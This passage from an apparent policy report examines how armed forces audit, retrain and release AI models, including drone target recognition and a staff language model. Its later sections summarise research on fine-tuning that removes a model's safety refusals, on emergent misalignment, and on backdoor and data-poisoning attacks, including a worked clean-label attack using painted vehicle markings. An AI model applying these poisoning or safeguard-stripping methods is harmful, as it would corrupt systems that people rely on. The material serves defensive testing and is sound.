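The command that wants the model can supply footage and explain how its operators work, but it shouldn't give the verdict because it is under pressure to get the model quickly. A defence test body has security clearances, firing ranges and captured enemy equipment, but it may answer to the same minister who announced the purchase. A civilian institute is less exposed to that pressure and usually knows more about large language models, but it may not be allowed to see the secret data the staff model has to work on.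 A contractor can add skilled people at short notice, but it will want the next contract. The ministry can reduce that conflict of interest by paying a fixed fee whatever the verdict, and by refusing auditors who also work for the supplier.

Britain has most of these bodies. AISI belongs to the government's science department, so it is independent of the armed forces, but it has no power to block a military purchase. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) has expertise in attacking AI systems. The Defence AI Centre (DAIC), which helps the forces adopt AI, is developing its own ability to evaluate AI systems. Dstl and the DAIC are both part of the Ministry of Defence, which buys the systems.

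The United States has a test office with a stronger legal position. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation reports to Congress as well as to the defence secretary, and a major weapon programme normally can't enter full production until the director has reported on its tests. But in May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office's staff cut from 94 to 46, saying that the office duplicated other work and that cutting it would save more than $300 million a year. In any case, a language model that the department rents as a service may never count as a major weapon programme.

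The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office also develops methods for testing AI. In August 2025 the department placed the office under Emil Michael, who later negotiated with Anthropic. An official in a dispute with a supplier isn't well placed to oversee a neutral test of its product, even if everyone acts in good faith. The closest US counterpart to AISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the Commerce Department, which tests models for security risks, largely under voluntary agreements with their developers.

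Britain is therefore stronger in civilian research than in legal authority, while the United States has the authority but has cut the staff who exercise it. A medium-sized state could combine research with legal authority by giving a small audit team a legal right to report to parliament. The Military Aviation Authority is a precedent. Britain created it after an inquiry into the 2006 loss of a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan, to regulate airworthiness from outside the commands that fly the aircraft.

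### Is assurance Britain's main gap?

techUK's *The UK’s defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance* (2026) argues that Britain has spent heavily on building and hosting AI while neglecting its ability to verify what the systems do. The article describes AISI, Dstl and DAIC as fragmented and under-resourced, at a time when the Ministry of Defence has more than 400 AI initiatives under way. It is a guest article for a trade association of technology companies, and it counts specialist AI assurance firms among Britain's strengths. Such firms would profit if the government took its advice to treat assurance as critical national infrastructure.

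Less partisan evidence supports part of the argument. Researchers from the Alan Turing Institute's security centre (CETaS) and Imperial College London interviewed people in defence, national security and policing. *Growing the UK's AI assurance market in defence and security* (techUK, 2026) reports their finding that government organisations want outside auditors because they lack skills and resources and need to check suppliers' claims. But the auditors are short of skills too, and they face unclear regulations and a lack of long-term funding. Buyers are often unsure what auditors offer, and there are barriers to sharing information.

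The article's main example, the Anthropic dispute, is weaker. The article presents it as an assurance failure in which the US military had no independent way to evaluate Claude, but the department had its own tests, as the California court found. The two sides disagreed mainly about who should decide how to use the model. Better tests couldn't have settled whether the company was entitled to refuse, though they might have shown whether Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

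Assurance is a gap in Britain, then, but probably not the main one, because a ministry that understood a foreign model perfectly could still lose access to the next version. More money would quickly improve tests of accuracy in snow or smoke, which mostly need footage and people. It would do much less to reduce uncertainty about hidden objectives, since the auditors who misjudged four models out of five already had expertise and good access.

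### Audit and urgent deployment

In a war, soldiers can die because an audit delays the use of a better model. If the current drone model misses 30% of enemy vehicles and a new one misses 15%, every week of testing leaves soldiers exposed to vehicles that the new model would have found. A commander could reasonably prefer the new model, despite its unknown faults, because the current one is known to have serious faults.

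Much of the delay is avoidable. The auditors in Taylor and colleagues' game prepared their methods before they received the models, and their hours were counted only from delivery. Their 240 person-hours amount to two weeks' work for three people. A standing team with its own footage, attack scripts and isolated test network could measure the drone model's accuracy in a few days, whereas a team that the ministry assembled after the purchase would spend months preparing. A guest article for techUK similarly argues that early assurance makes rapid deployment sustainable.

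The army can also release a model in stages. After a short audit, the drone model could mark vehicles for an operator who also watches the raw video, while the auditors continue their test attacks and back-door scans. The staff model could summarise old reports before it drafts any orders. Each temporary approval should have an end date, or a busy headquarters will treat it as permanent.

Past a certain point, another month of ordinary trials would hardly change the chance of finding a rare trigger, so the auditors have no good reason to delay an urgent model for more testing. They can report what they couldn't rule out and recommend limits on the actions that the model's outputs may initiate. If a commander decides to deploy a model against their advice, the commander should sign a record of that decision by name, and the auditors should keep a copy.

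## Retraining a model in the theatre of operations

An audit measures how a model performed on the day of the test. A week later, the enemy may change what the model sees, and a commander who accepted a miss rate of 2% could then be relying on a model that misses far more. The army can correct the model only if someone collects and labels new data and has the right to alter the model.

### Why field models go out of date

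Anything that changes the images a recognition model receives can cause drift, and the enemy is often responsible for the change. *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence (RASAI) as a Capability*, an Australian Army article by West, Keene and colleagues, reports that in mid-2022 Russian forces adopted new camouflage and decoys that confused the object recognition on Ukrainian reconnaissance drones. The article also describes an exercise in which US Marines got past an AI surveillance system by somersaulting and hiding under cardboard boxes. The system's training data contained no people who moved like that.

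Terrain also affects how well a model recognises targets. Navy SBIR's *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments*, a US Navy call for research proposals, notes that recognition gets worse in coastal waters, where marine life clutters the picture and the seabed varies. An army can cause drift itself by fitting a new camera to its drones. Jamming can fill a video feed with noise that the training images lacked, and a model that spots incoming drones has to learn each new type. Ukraine's military says battlefield technology changes every few months, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months*, so a model updated once a year would be out of date for most of the year.

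Retraining isn't always the remedy. When jamming cut the radio links to robotic vehicles in a NATO exercise, technicians fitted different radios and an optical link overnight, and the vehicles were ready for the next day's mission.

### One retraining cycle

Suppose the enemy starts covering its trucks with a new kind of net, and the medium-sized state's drone model begins to miss them. An operator watching the raw video notices and reports the misses.

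Twenty drones that each film for two hours a day collect 40 hours of video daily, or about 90 GB at 5 megabits per second. Sending it over a 2-megabit-per-second link would take 100 hours, so the army has to select footage near the front and send only that, or move the drives by vehicle. Nexithon Technologies' *The Navy Bought Data Plumbing, Not Robots* (2026) describes a similar US Navy arrangement, a new system for five destroyers that sends selected camera clips ashore for retraining.

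**Select.** The 40 hours contain more than four million frames, most of them nearly identical. Software can pick out frames where the model was unsure or an operator corrected it. Specialists should add some random frames, because a model can also be wrong when it is confident. They end up with 2,000 frames.

Someone who knows the enemy's vehicles labels the frames by drawing a box around each vehicle and naming it. At 30 seconds a frame, this takes about 17 hours, or a long day for two people.

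To retrain the model, the engineers mix the new frames with older ones so that it can still recognize the vehicles it was trained on before. Training is one of the shortest steps in the cycle. With 20,000 images, each used ten times, and a chip that processes 200 images per second, it takes about 17 minutes.

Engineers run the old and new models on footage that neither has trained on, taken on different days and in different places. They count misses and false alarms separately for netted trucks, uncovered trucks and civilian vehicles. After this comparison, the new model must still pass its release tests.

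**Distribute.** Engineers convert the model for the drone's processor, sign the file and send it to the drones. A 50 MB model takes a little over three minutes to send on the 2-megabit-per-second link, but each drone has to be on the ground to receive it. The unit should record which drones have the new version.

A practised team could finish all this in three or four days if nobody had to wait for approval. The US military wants software for this work that covers much the same steps. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Arize Ai*, a product page from the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, lists monitoring after deployment, data extraction, rapid retraining and conversion for specific hardware, then validation and redeployment.

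### The vehicles nobody labels

The labelling step can hide the fault that the army is trying to correct. Suppose there are 100 enemy vehicles in an area and the model finds 80. To save time, the labellers check only the objects that the model marked. They confirm all 80, and the model appears to have missed nothing:

apparent detection rate = 80 ÷ 80 = 100%

true detection rate = 80 ÷ 100 = 80%

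The 20 missed vehicles never enter the next training set, which makes the new model worse than it could be. Suppose the model found 68 of the 70 vehicles in the open but only 12 of the 30 under the new nets. Netted vehicles would be 30% of those present but only 15% of the labelled examples (12 of 80). The next training set would contain too few of the vehicles the model most needs to learn to detect.

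The labellers can avoid this by completely searching some randomly chosen frames, whether or not the model marked anything in them. They can also check the model against a separate source. If a ground patrol finds 50 vehicles in the same area and the model had marked 40 of them, the model is finding about 80% of the vehicles there. Its 80 detections then suggest a total of 80 ÷ 0.8 = 100. This works only if the patrol and the model miss different vehicles. If both miss the best-hidden ones, the estimate will be too low.

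Ukraine's records show how easily such a bias can arise. Troops upload video of their strikes to DELTA, the country's battlefield management system, and specialists at Brave1, a government defence technology programme, verify it. Averre (2026), in *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback*, reported 257,264 drone hits for October, up from about 105,800 in January. These records are excellent data on whether a drone reached its target, but they cover only targets that somebody had already found. DELTA also collects live drone feeds, which Ukraine could search for vehicles that nobody attacked.

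The same caution applies to the best-known Ukrainian accuracy figure. In *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine reports that its system detects 70% of enemy targets in real time, but does not explain how it measured this. If it counted only targets that the system or a person eventually found, the true share would be lower.

### Ways to update a model

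Retraining in the strict sense is only one of several ways to change what a model can do.

| Method | What changes | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | All weights, starting from nothing | A new drone model after major changes | Needs the whole training set |
| Fine-tuning | All weights, starting from the existing model | Regular updates to the drone model | May damage older abilities |
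| Adapter | A small set of added numbers | Adjusting the staff model at a forward base | Works only with the exact model it was trained on |
| Reference library | Stored pictures or documents, no weights | New orders, or a new variant of a known vehicle | Cannot help if the model overlooks the object |
| Learning on the device | Memory or weights, during use | Robots that lose contact for long periods | Changes take effect before anyone reviews them |

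An adapter saves work because most of the model stays frozen. A language model consists largely of matrices, which are rectangular tables of weights. One with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds

4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers

Instead of changing these, engineers add two thin matrices beside the large one. The first reduces the layer's 4,096 input values to 16, and the second expands those 16 back to 4,096, which the model adds to the layer's normal output. The number 16 is the adapter's rank. Together the two matrices hold

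(4,096 × 16) + (16 × 4,096) = 131,072 numbers

or about 0.8% of the original. The low rank also limits what the adapter can learn, because every adjustment has to pass through 16 values. That is often enough for a new report format or vocabulary but may be too little for a large body of new knowledge.

Training an adapter takes much less hardware than retraining the whole model. A common training method needs about 16 bytes of memory for each parameter it trains, because it stores corrections and running averages as well as the parameter itself. Fine-tuning all 20 billion parameters of the smaller staff model would therefore take about 320 GB, not counting working memory, which in practice means a server with eight large chips. If an adapter had 0.8% as many parameters as the whole model, training it would need less than 3 GB on top of the 40 GB of frozen weights, which fits on one chip.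 The finished adapter would be about 320 MB and would take 26 seconds to send over a 100-megabit link, compared with 53 minutes for the full model.

A model that uses a reference library can be updated without any retraining. For the staff model, the library is the searchable store of orders and reports. For a recognition model, it can be a set of example pictures, each converted by the model into a list of numbers. When the drone sees a vehicle, the software converts the new picture in the same way and looks for the closest match. Adding a new vehicle may take only 20 good photographs. Air forces have long done something similar in electronic warfare, where specialists update an aircraft's library of radar signatures in or near the theatre. West and colleagues treat this as proof that field updates can become routine, although a radar signature is much simpler to update than a neural network.

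### Learning on the device

In principle a drone could also learn while flying. Training its model, which has about 50 million parameters, would need only modest memory, but nobody on board can label what the drone sees. If it uses its own predictions as labels, it will reinforce its mistakes. The army could end up with 500 drones running 500 different models, and an enemy who shot one down would destroy whatever it had learned.

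*Continual Field-Adaptive Models (CFAMs) for Post-Deployment Physical AI* (Singh, Pancholi and colleagues, 2026) describes a more controlled version for robots that handle objects or move over rough ground. The robot's main networks stay frozen after it leaves the laboratory. In the field, the robot divides a task into skills, retrieves a stored example of each skill and adjusts the example's geometry to fit the scene. If this succeeds in a slightly unfamiliar situation, such as when an object is farther away than usual, the robot stores the result as a new example in one step, without an operator's label.

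In tests on a changing stream of tasks, this raised the rate of successful actions from 74.0% to 87.9%. In separate simulations that measured forgetting, the system's performance on earlier tasks fell by 0.5 percentage points after it had learned a series of tasks, compared with 11.4 points for a system that used adapters. The company Skylark Labs led the work, with researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley, so an independent team should repeat it before an army relies on the numbers.

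The results also cover a narrower problem than the drone model's. Singh and colleagues exclude situations unrelated to any known skill, and they did not evaluate learning from detected failures. The robot adds only cases it classifies as successful, whereas the most useful additions for the drone model would be the vehicles it missed. Because the weights never change, their hash stays the same while the robot's behaviour changes, so auditors would have to track the stored examples as well.

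### On the drone, at a forward base or at home

| Place | What can be done there | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Drone | Run the model, flag uncertain clips, add library entries | Little power, no labeller, and the drone may not return |
| Forward base with one server | Label footage, fine-tune the drone model, train an adapter for the staff model, compare versions | Few specialists, and data from only one area |
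| National data centre | Retrain the drone model from nothing, fine-tune the whole staff model, combine data from every brigade | Depends on a link or a courier |

None of the three could pre-train a large language model.

A forward base can react fastest, but its data may be misleading. A brigade that fights in a pine forest for a month could produce a model that works well there but badly in a town. The national data centre can add footage from other brigades, but every transfer takes time. A reasonable compromise is for the base to issue a quick correction, which the data centre later replaces with a version trained on data from all the brigades.

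Ukraine's developers have made retraining in theatre easier by keeping their models small. They favour specialised models that train on limited datasets, run on cheap chips and can be changed quickly, according to Halldale's *Ukraine advances AI driven autonomous systems*. They also encrypt the software on board, so that an enemy who captures a drone learns less from it.

### How quickly armed forces have done it

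The best-documented case is Project AMMO, in which the US Navy and the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) set out to speed up updates for underwater drones that look for mines. The drones use sonar and cameras, and a recognition model has to tell a mine from a fish trap. Before the project, the Navy updated this software only when it serviced the vehicle, which could delay a better model by months. The project separated the two schedules. ExecutiveBiz reported that tools from Arize AI, Domino Data Lab, Fiddler AI, Latent AI, and Weights & Biases went into production after the prototype stage.

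The Navy tried the new process at an exercise in autumn 2023. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reported a 97% cut in update time, from six months to a few days. But this was an exercise, and the figure comes from the organisations that ran the project.

The supplier, Domino, has published different figures for how long an update takes. *Mean time to effect* (2026) gives six days for retraining, down from 12 months, and six days for deployment, down from six months, which makes 12 days in total if one follows the other. A case study of the same project, *U.S. Navy improves underwater mine detection with Domino Data Lab*, gives two weeks for each, or four weeks in total. Either would be a large improvement, but a navy that plans for six days may need four weeks.

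In April 2026, during the effort to clear Iranian mines from the Strait of Hormuz, the Navy gave Domino a further contract worth up to $99.7 million. Domino's chief operating officer, Thomas Robinson, said underwater drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian ones in a week rather than a year. *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino* (Stone, 2026) presents this as an illustration rather than something the Navy had done. The Navy had no immediate comment.

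| Case | Time for an update | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| US Navy exercise, 2023 | A few days, previously six months | Result that the Navy and DIU announced |
| Domino, 2026 | 6 days to retrain and 6 to deploy | Supplier's account |
| Domino case study | Two weeks to retrain and two to deploy | Supplier's account |
| Ukrainian drones, 2022 | "Within days" | Later description, with no measurement |
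| Hormuz example, 2026 | A week | Supplier's hypothetical case |
| West and colleagues | 24 to 72 hours | Proposed target |

These cycle times measure the speed of retraining, not how many more mines the vehicles find. There is some evidence of practical benefit, as gCaptain reported an official as saying that the AI tools let the Navy use 10 fewer sailors on missions that had become two days shorter. But this benefit comes from having automatic recognition at all, so it doesn't show what faster retraining adds.

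Most of the computing also took place outside the theatre. According to Domino, the project's platform runs in AWS GovCloud, Amazon's cloud for the US government. Data are sent home for retraining, and the new model is then sent back to the theatre. For the medium-sized state, the equivalent would be a national data centre, or a foreign cloud with all the problems of live access.

### How much retraining improves a model

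The most detailed public test of a retrained military language model comes from the company EdgeRunner AI. In *EdgeRunner 20B*, FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an open-weight OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters, small enough to run on a powerful laptop or a local server. They tested whether it could match GPT-5, then one of the strongest models available, on military questions.

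The team started with military documents and websites. One language model summarised each document, another wrote questions and answers from it, and a third rejected or corrected the poor ones. This produced 1.6 million training records. To find good settings, the team carried out more than 40 full fine-tuning runs on a cluster of several servers. Training on small batches disturbed the model's reasoning, and adding machine-written reasoning to the records made the results worse. A forward base that tried fine-tuning without this kind of experience could easily damage its staff model, so the national data centre should send it a tested training recipe along with the weights.

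The comparison used four sets of questions, each at three levels of reasoning effort. EdgeRunner 20B was significantly better than GPT-5 in three of the 12 comparisons and significantly worse in two. The other seven counted as ties because the test detected no reliable difference. On the 142 cyber operations questions, for example, EdgeRunner 20B had 39% more error than GPT-5 at medium effort, but the uncertainty was larger than that difference because there were so few questions. Its significant losses were on general military knowledge at low effort and combat medicine at high effort. The medical result would matter to any unit planning to use the model to treat casualties.

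The results also warrant caution because the company keeps its test questions secret and another language model graded the answers. Three of the four test sets came from a version of the process that had generated the training records, which may have favoured the retrained model, although the team removed close duplicates and army officers checked the questions. The retrained model won none of the three comparisons on the cyber questions, which a former army expert wrote without AI help.

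The model kept most of its general abilities. It did significantly worse than the original in only one of 18 comparisons on general tests, on school mathematics at low reasoning effort. The experiment shows that a small model can come close to a much larger one on knowledge taken from documents. It doesn't show that a brigade could do the same with field reports, and developers have released much stronger models since 2025.

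Ukraine's experience is closer to combat but harder to interpret. Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians* reports that Ukrainian developers retrained publicly available models on combat data, and that the share of drones hitting their targets rose from 10–20% to about 70–80%. The underlying study, CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, attributes that gain to autonomous navigation, which lets a drone complete its attack without a pilot or a radio link. Retraining helped make such drones possible, but nobody has measured how much of the gain came from it.

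### Who does the work

In the Ukrainian camouflage case of 2022, soldiers sent new images to volunteer engineers, who retrained the model remotely. West and colleagues admire the speed but worry about the method, because different units might find different volunteers and end up with incompatible drones, and because nobody was responsible for checking quality.

They propose a standing unit for the Australian forces, with AI technicians, robotics engineers, software integrators and digital support specialists. It would prepare, check and distribute updates, daily if necessary, within limits commanders had approved in advance. It would also keep links to universities and government laboratories. They base the proposal on an existing Australian unit that supplies new electronic warfare data to aircraft.

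Australia is far from being able to retrain models in theatre. West and colleagues find that its forces have no uniformed machine-learning engineers, no quick way to approve software changes in the field, and no doctrine on the subject. Most data from their autonomous systems are in formats or on networks that tactical units can't use for retraining. Changes typically have to go through the manufacturer or the procurement system. West and colleagues want contracts to rule out closed designs that prevent field changes. Such a rule would exclude the medium-sized state's encrypted drone model unless the supplier also delivered a training tool.

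The proposal depends on putting specialists in tactical units. The evidence for this is thin, because the Ukrainian volunteers and the AMMO developers both worked at a distance. Putting four specialists in each of six brigades would require 24 people, in addition to those who maintain the field servers. A small army might do better with a central team of ten and one trained liaison officer per brigade, although updates would be slower when the link fails.

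### Rights over battlefield data

All these people are of little use if the supplier owns the footage. A company that operates drones in a war normally logs their flights, including how enemy jamming affected them, and developers need those logs to improve the next version. *Ethical, legal, and social challenges of data economy in defence* (Kot, Nebe and Taddeo, 2025) reviewed policies in NATO and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. It found that only Germany, the UK and the US had published policies giving the state some control over battlefield data, and that only the US had policies on using the data to develop AI.

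Even the US position is weak. The US government's rights over technical data usually depend on who paid to develop the product, and are unlimited only if public money paid for all of it. A 2024 report by the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the department often could not access data from systems it subscribed to. Britain's Ministry of Defence has acknowledged that suppliers and other outside parties hold much of its data.

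Companies can reasonably object to handing everything over, because their logs may reveal how a product works and a government could pass them to a competitor. Kot and colleagues accept that this might discourage investment. They suggest treating battlefield data as a "club good", which many members can use without depleting it, while a manager, here the defence ministry, decides who joins and on what terms.

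Ukraine has built something close to such a club. Its Avengers Labs platform holds 5 million labelled frames, mostly from DELTA, showing tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones. The ministry also runs a system on this data that processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month. Companies that want to train models on Avengers Labs must sign a licence and have no owners or managers with ties to Russia. More than 100 Ukrainian companies already use a second platform, Brave1 Dataroom, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*.

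Some footage reaches developers by other routes. Hale (2026) reported in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* that Enabled Intelligence would train models for drones on 500,000 hours of video from the war. A state in Ukraine's position needs to know what rights it gave away each time it accepted foreign drones or software, because it can't take back footage that has left the country.

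### Sharing data with allies

Ukraine began opening its data to allies in March 2026. On 24 August it signed an AI partnership with Britain. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning* (2026), the deal makes the UK the first foreign partner to get access to Avengers Labs. In return, Ukraine can draw on British universities, researchers and technology companies. One pilot project combines Ukrainian data with British technology to turn buried fibre-optic cables into sensors that detect intruders at military bases. Janes (2026) reported that the UK was also considering using the battlefield data for decision support and target identification.

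The text of the agreement, the Prime Minister's Office's *Joint Declaration of Intent* (2026), promises to respect each country's sovereignty over its data and starts with pilot projects. It covers cooperation between governments, companies and researchers, including joint assurance of the models. It isn't legally binding, so either side could stop. A British company that built a product around Ukrainian data would depend on Ukraine's continued consent, much as an army depends on a supplier for the next version of a model.

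Mukhina (2026) reported in *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* that, by late September, up to 12 British defence companies were allowed to train models inside the platform, while the data stayed within Ukraine's protected system. This protects the images better than sending copies would, but the finished model's weights may still reveal parts of them. The licence also needs to settle whether Ukraine can use a model that a British company trained there, and where the company may sell it.

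Thales proposes ways for countries to train models together without showing each other their data or best models. In transfer learning, as Thales' *AI in Defence* uses the term, each country takes the same pre-trained model and improves it separately. A buyer could adapt a French mine detector to its own harbours this way without sending sonar images to France. However, the countries don't benefit from one another's improvements, and Thales points out that a detector trained only on images from the harbour of Toulon would do worse than one trained on many kinds of seabed.

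In collaborative learning, each country trains a copy of the model on its own images and shares only the resulting changes to the weights. If three countries with equal amounts of data would change a particular weight by +0.02, +0.05 and −0.01, the shared model changes it by the average, +0.02. The countries do this for every weight, over many rounds. The changes can still reveal something about the images, so Thales adds cryptographic protection to the exchange. One country's bad labels, whether accidental or deliberate, would also affect everyone's model.

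Countries can remove secrets from images before training, for example by deleting metadata or lowering the resolution so that nobody can infer what a satellite is capable of. This can make the model less accurate. If a truck is 40 pixels long, halving the resolution leaves the model only 20 pixels to tell it from a missile launcher. Thales acknowledges the trade-off and sells tools for assessing it, along with watermarks that help to detect unauthorised use of a model and software for retraining on disconnected networks. It doesn't publish measurements of how much these protections reduce accuracy, so a buyer should ask for a trial on its own images.

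## Testing and approving a retrained model

An audit covers only the version the auditors tested. But if the medium-sized state repeated the full audit after every retraining, its drone model would always lag behind the enemy's nets and decoys. The state needs a shorter test for updates, and the design of that test depends on what retraining can break.

### Overfitting and forgetting

A model overfits when it learns accidental features of its training data. For example, a drone model that a brigade retrains in a pine forest could do badly in a town.

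Retraining can make a model forget older skills because it adjusts the weights those skills depend on. A model retrained only on trucks under camouflage nets may get worse at spotting tanks in the open. Mixing in frames from the earlier training data helps, but only with the vehicles and places they show. Language models can also overfit and forget.

The overall score can hide this damage. Suppose testers run the old and new drone models on the same 2,000 vehicle sightings and count every missed or mislabelled vehicle as an error.

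| Vehicle | Sightings | Errors, old version | Errors, new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military trucks under nets | 400 | 160 (40%) | 40 (10%) |
| Other military vehicles | 1,000 | 50 (5%) | 42 (4.2%) |
| Civilian lorries | 550 | 28 (5.1%) | 28 (5.1%) |
| Ambulances | 50 | 2 (4%) | 10 (20%) |
| All vehicles | 2,000 | 240 (12%) | 120 (6%) |

Accuracy rises from 88% to 94%, but the new version gets one ambulance in five wrong, perhaps because the new frames showed many muddy, canvas-covered trucks and no ambulances. A commander who saw only the accuracy figures would approve the update. The law of war protects ambulances from attack, and marking one as a military truck could get patients killed.

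Fifty sightings are enough to show that this is probably not bad luck. If the new version repeats both of the old errors and adds eight, the two versions disagree on eight ambulances, and the old one is right every time. If they were equally good, the chance of that would be

(1/2)⁸ ≈ 0.4%

Showing that the error rate is acceptably low takes far more data. To be 95% confident that it is below 1%, the testers would need about 300 ambulance sightings without an error. Few ambulances appear in ordinary drone footage, so the army may have to film its own ambulances from the air, in mud and snow.

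### Weakened safeguards and wider misbehaviour

Fine-tuning a language model can also weaken the refusals its supplier trained into it, a risk that doesn't arise with a model that only labels pictures. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi and colleagues (2023) overcame the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with only 10 harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. Harmless training data also weakened the safeguards, but less. An army may want its staff model to stop refusing questions about weapons, but the same training could also make it willing to help a user steal a colleague's password.

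Narrow faults in the training data can also make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, so the code alone did not cause it.

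Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced the effect with other data, including bad medical advice, and in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. A rank-1 adapter was enough. A brigade that trains only a rank-16 adapter for its staff model therefore can't assume that the adapter is too small to do harm.

Better training settings may not solve the problem. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule, which sets how strongly each stage of training adjusts the weights. They found no convincing case in which the model learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere. They also compared the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. The changes on the training prompts overlapped considerably with those on the test questions, which may help explain why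 the fault spreads.

Zhang and colleagues stress that the misalignment is uneven. A model may answer some questions well and others badly, so five or ten test questions could easily miss the problem. The model's internal activity before fine-tuning gave some indication of which questions it would later answer badly, and testers might eventually use this to choose their questions. An army would have to detect the misalignment before it could repair it, but repair has worked in the laboratory. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that fine-tuning a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples restored its behaviour.

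These experiments used code and civilian advice, so they do not show what would happen if a brigade fine-tuned a model on, for example, its own deception plans. They are still a good reason to test a retrained staff model on subjects its new training data did not cover.

### Data planted by an enemy

An enemy who knows that an army retrains its models on field data can try to plant harmful examples in that data, an attack called poisoning. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison.

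*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents in the pre-training text were enough to teach language models of every size tested to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters and trained on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The number of documents needed stayed about the same even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Smaller experiments showed the same pattern in fine-tuning.

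If the number of poisoned examples needed to plant a back door is roughly constant, a large training set offers little protection and makes the poison harder to find. In a brigade's set of 1,000 reports, 250 poisoned ones would be a quarter, and a careful reader would probably notice them. Among the 1.6 million records that FitzGerald and colleagues used for their military model, they would be about 0.016%. But producing gibberish is a very simple behaviour, and subtler back doors may need more examples. Further training on examples of the model ignoring the trigger can weaken a back door, but a defender has to know the trigger to write them.

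The figure of 250 concerns language models and isn't direct evidence about drones. The evidence on image recognition is older and comes from smaller models. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg trained a model to misread stop signs as speed limit signs when the stop signs carried a sticker. When they took a poisoned model trained on US road signs and retrained it on Swedish ones, the back door partly survived, and accuracy fell by about 25% on average when the trigger was present. An army therefore can't count on its own retraining to remove a back door that came with the supplier's model.

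*Poison Frogs!* (Shafahi et al., 2018) showed that a single altered picture could make an image model misclassify one chosen target when most of the model was frozen during retraining. When all the weights could change, the attack needed about 50 altered pictures. The pictures looked normal and had correct labels. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* calls poison that must pass human inspection "clean label".

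An enemy might achieve something similar by painting vehicles. Suppose it paints a white diagonal stripe on civilian lorries near the front for a month. Drones film the lorries, and specialists correctly label them as civilian. The retrained model learns to associate the stripe with civilian lorries, and the enemy then paints the stripe on its missile launchers. Checking the labels would not reveal the attack, because every label is correct.

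The army can make this harder by recording where each frame came from and limiting how many come from one place or day. Testers can also look for markings that are common in the new data, digitally add them to pictures of known military vehicles and see whether the model's output changes. For the staff model, the simplest precaution is to keep captured documents out of the fine-tuning data.

### A release procedure for the drone model

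The retraining team's comparison, described earlier, is only the first check. The auditors should keep a frozen test set that the team never sees, with plenty of protected vehicles and footage from every region where the army may fight. If engineers tried 50 versions and released whichever scored best on this set, part of that version's lead would be luck. The auditors can limit this by testing only one or two candidates per update and telling the engineers which classes failed without showing them the footage.

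A frozen set can't include a net that the enemy introduced last week, so the testers also need a new field set. Other units must have filmed it, and specialists must have searched it completely.

The testers then run both versions on both sets and compare the results class by class. They should agree on the limits before seeing any results, or a commander who badly needs the update will be tempted to relax them. For example, the new version might have to halve the errors on netted trucks, lose no more than one percentage point on any other military class, and make no more errors on ambulances or civilian lorries than the last fully audited version.

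Passing these tests does not prove that a retrained model is safe. Britain's Military Aviation Authority (2025) warned that AI differs from ordinary software in how engineers verify detailed requirements, and that the resulting risks can be hard to quantify in a safety case. It said it could not yet prescribe a solution without "architectural mitigation", meaning limiting the risk through the design of the wider system.

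One such measure is a trial in which the new version processes live or recorded video while the operator sees only the old version's marks. If the drones film 800 vehicles in two days and the two versions' results differ for 5% of them, specialists have to examine only those 40 and a random sample of the rest. The sample is needed because both versions may be wrong about the same vehicle.

The army can then install the new version on two of its 20 drones for three days, on eight for the next three, and finally on all of them. This limits the harm from a fault, but it is a poor way to find a rare one. Two drones that fly two hours a day complete 12 flying hours in three days. If a fault appears on average once in 200 hours, the chance of seeing it in that time is only

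1 − (1 − 1/200)¹² ≈ 6%

Each drone should also keep the previous approved version, so that a technician can restore it in minutes without a link to the capital, a step called rollback. Some devices block the installation of older software, because attackers could otherwise bring back a version with known flaws. The army needs an exception for the last approved version, and written rules on who may order a rollback. After a rollback, the drones would again miss the netted trucks.

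The tests take one day, the trial two and the first two stages of the release six, so the procedure adds nine days to the three or four needed for retraining. In an emergency, the army could install the new version everywhere after the trial. Shortening the staged release would be safer than shortening the ambulance test, which takes only a few hours once the footage exists.

For the staff model, testers should also ask questions on unrelated subjects, try to make it reveal secrets, and repeat the auditors' back-door scan. They should ask each question several times, because a language model may give a bad answer only occasionally.

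### Rules that trigger a new approval

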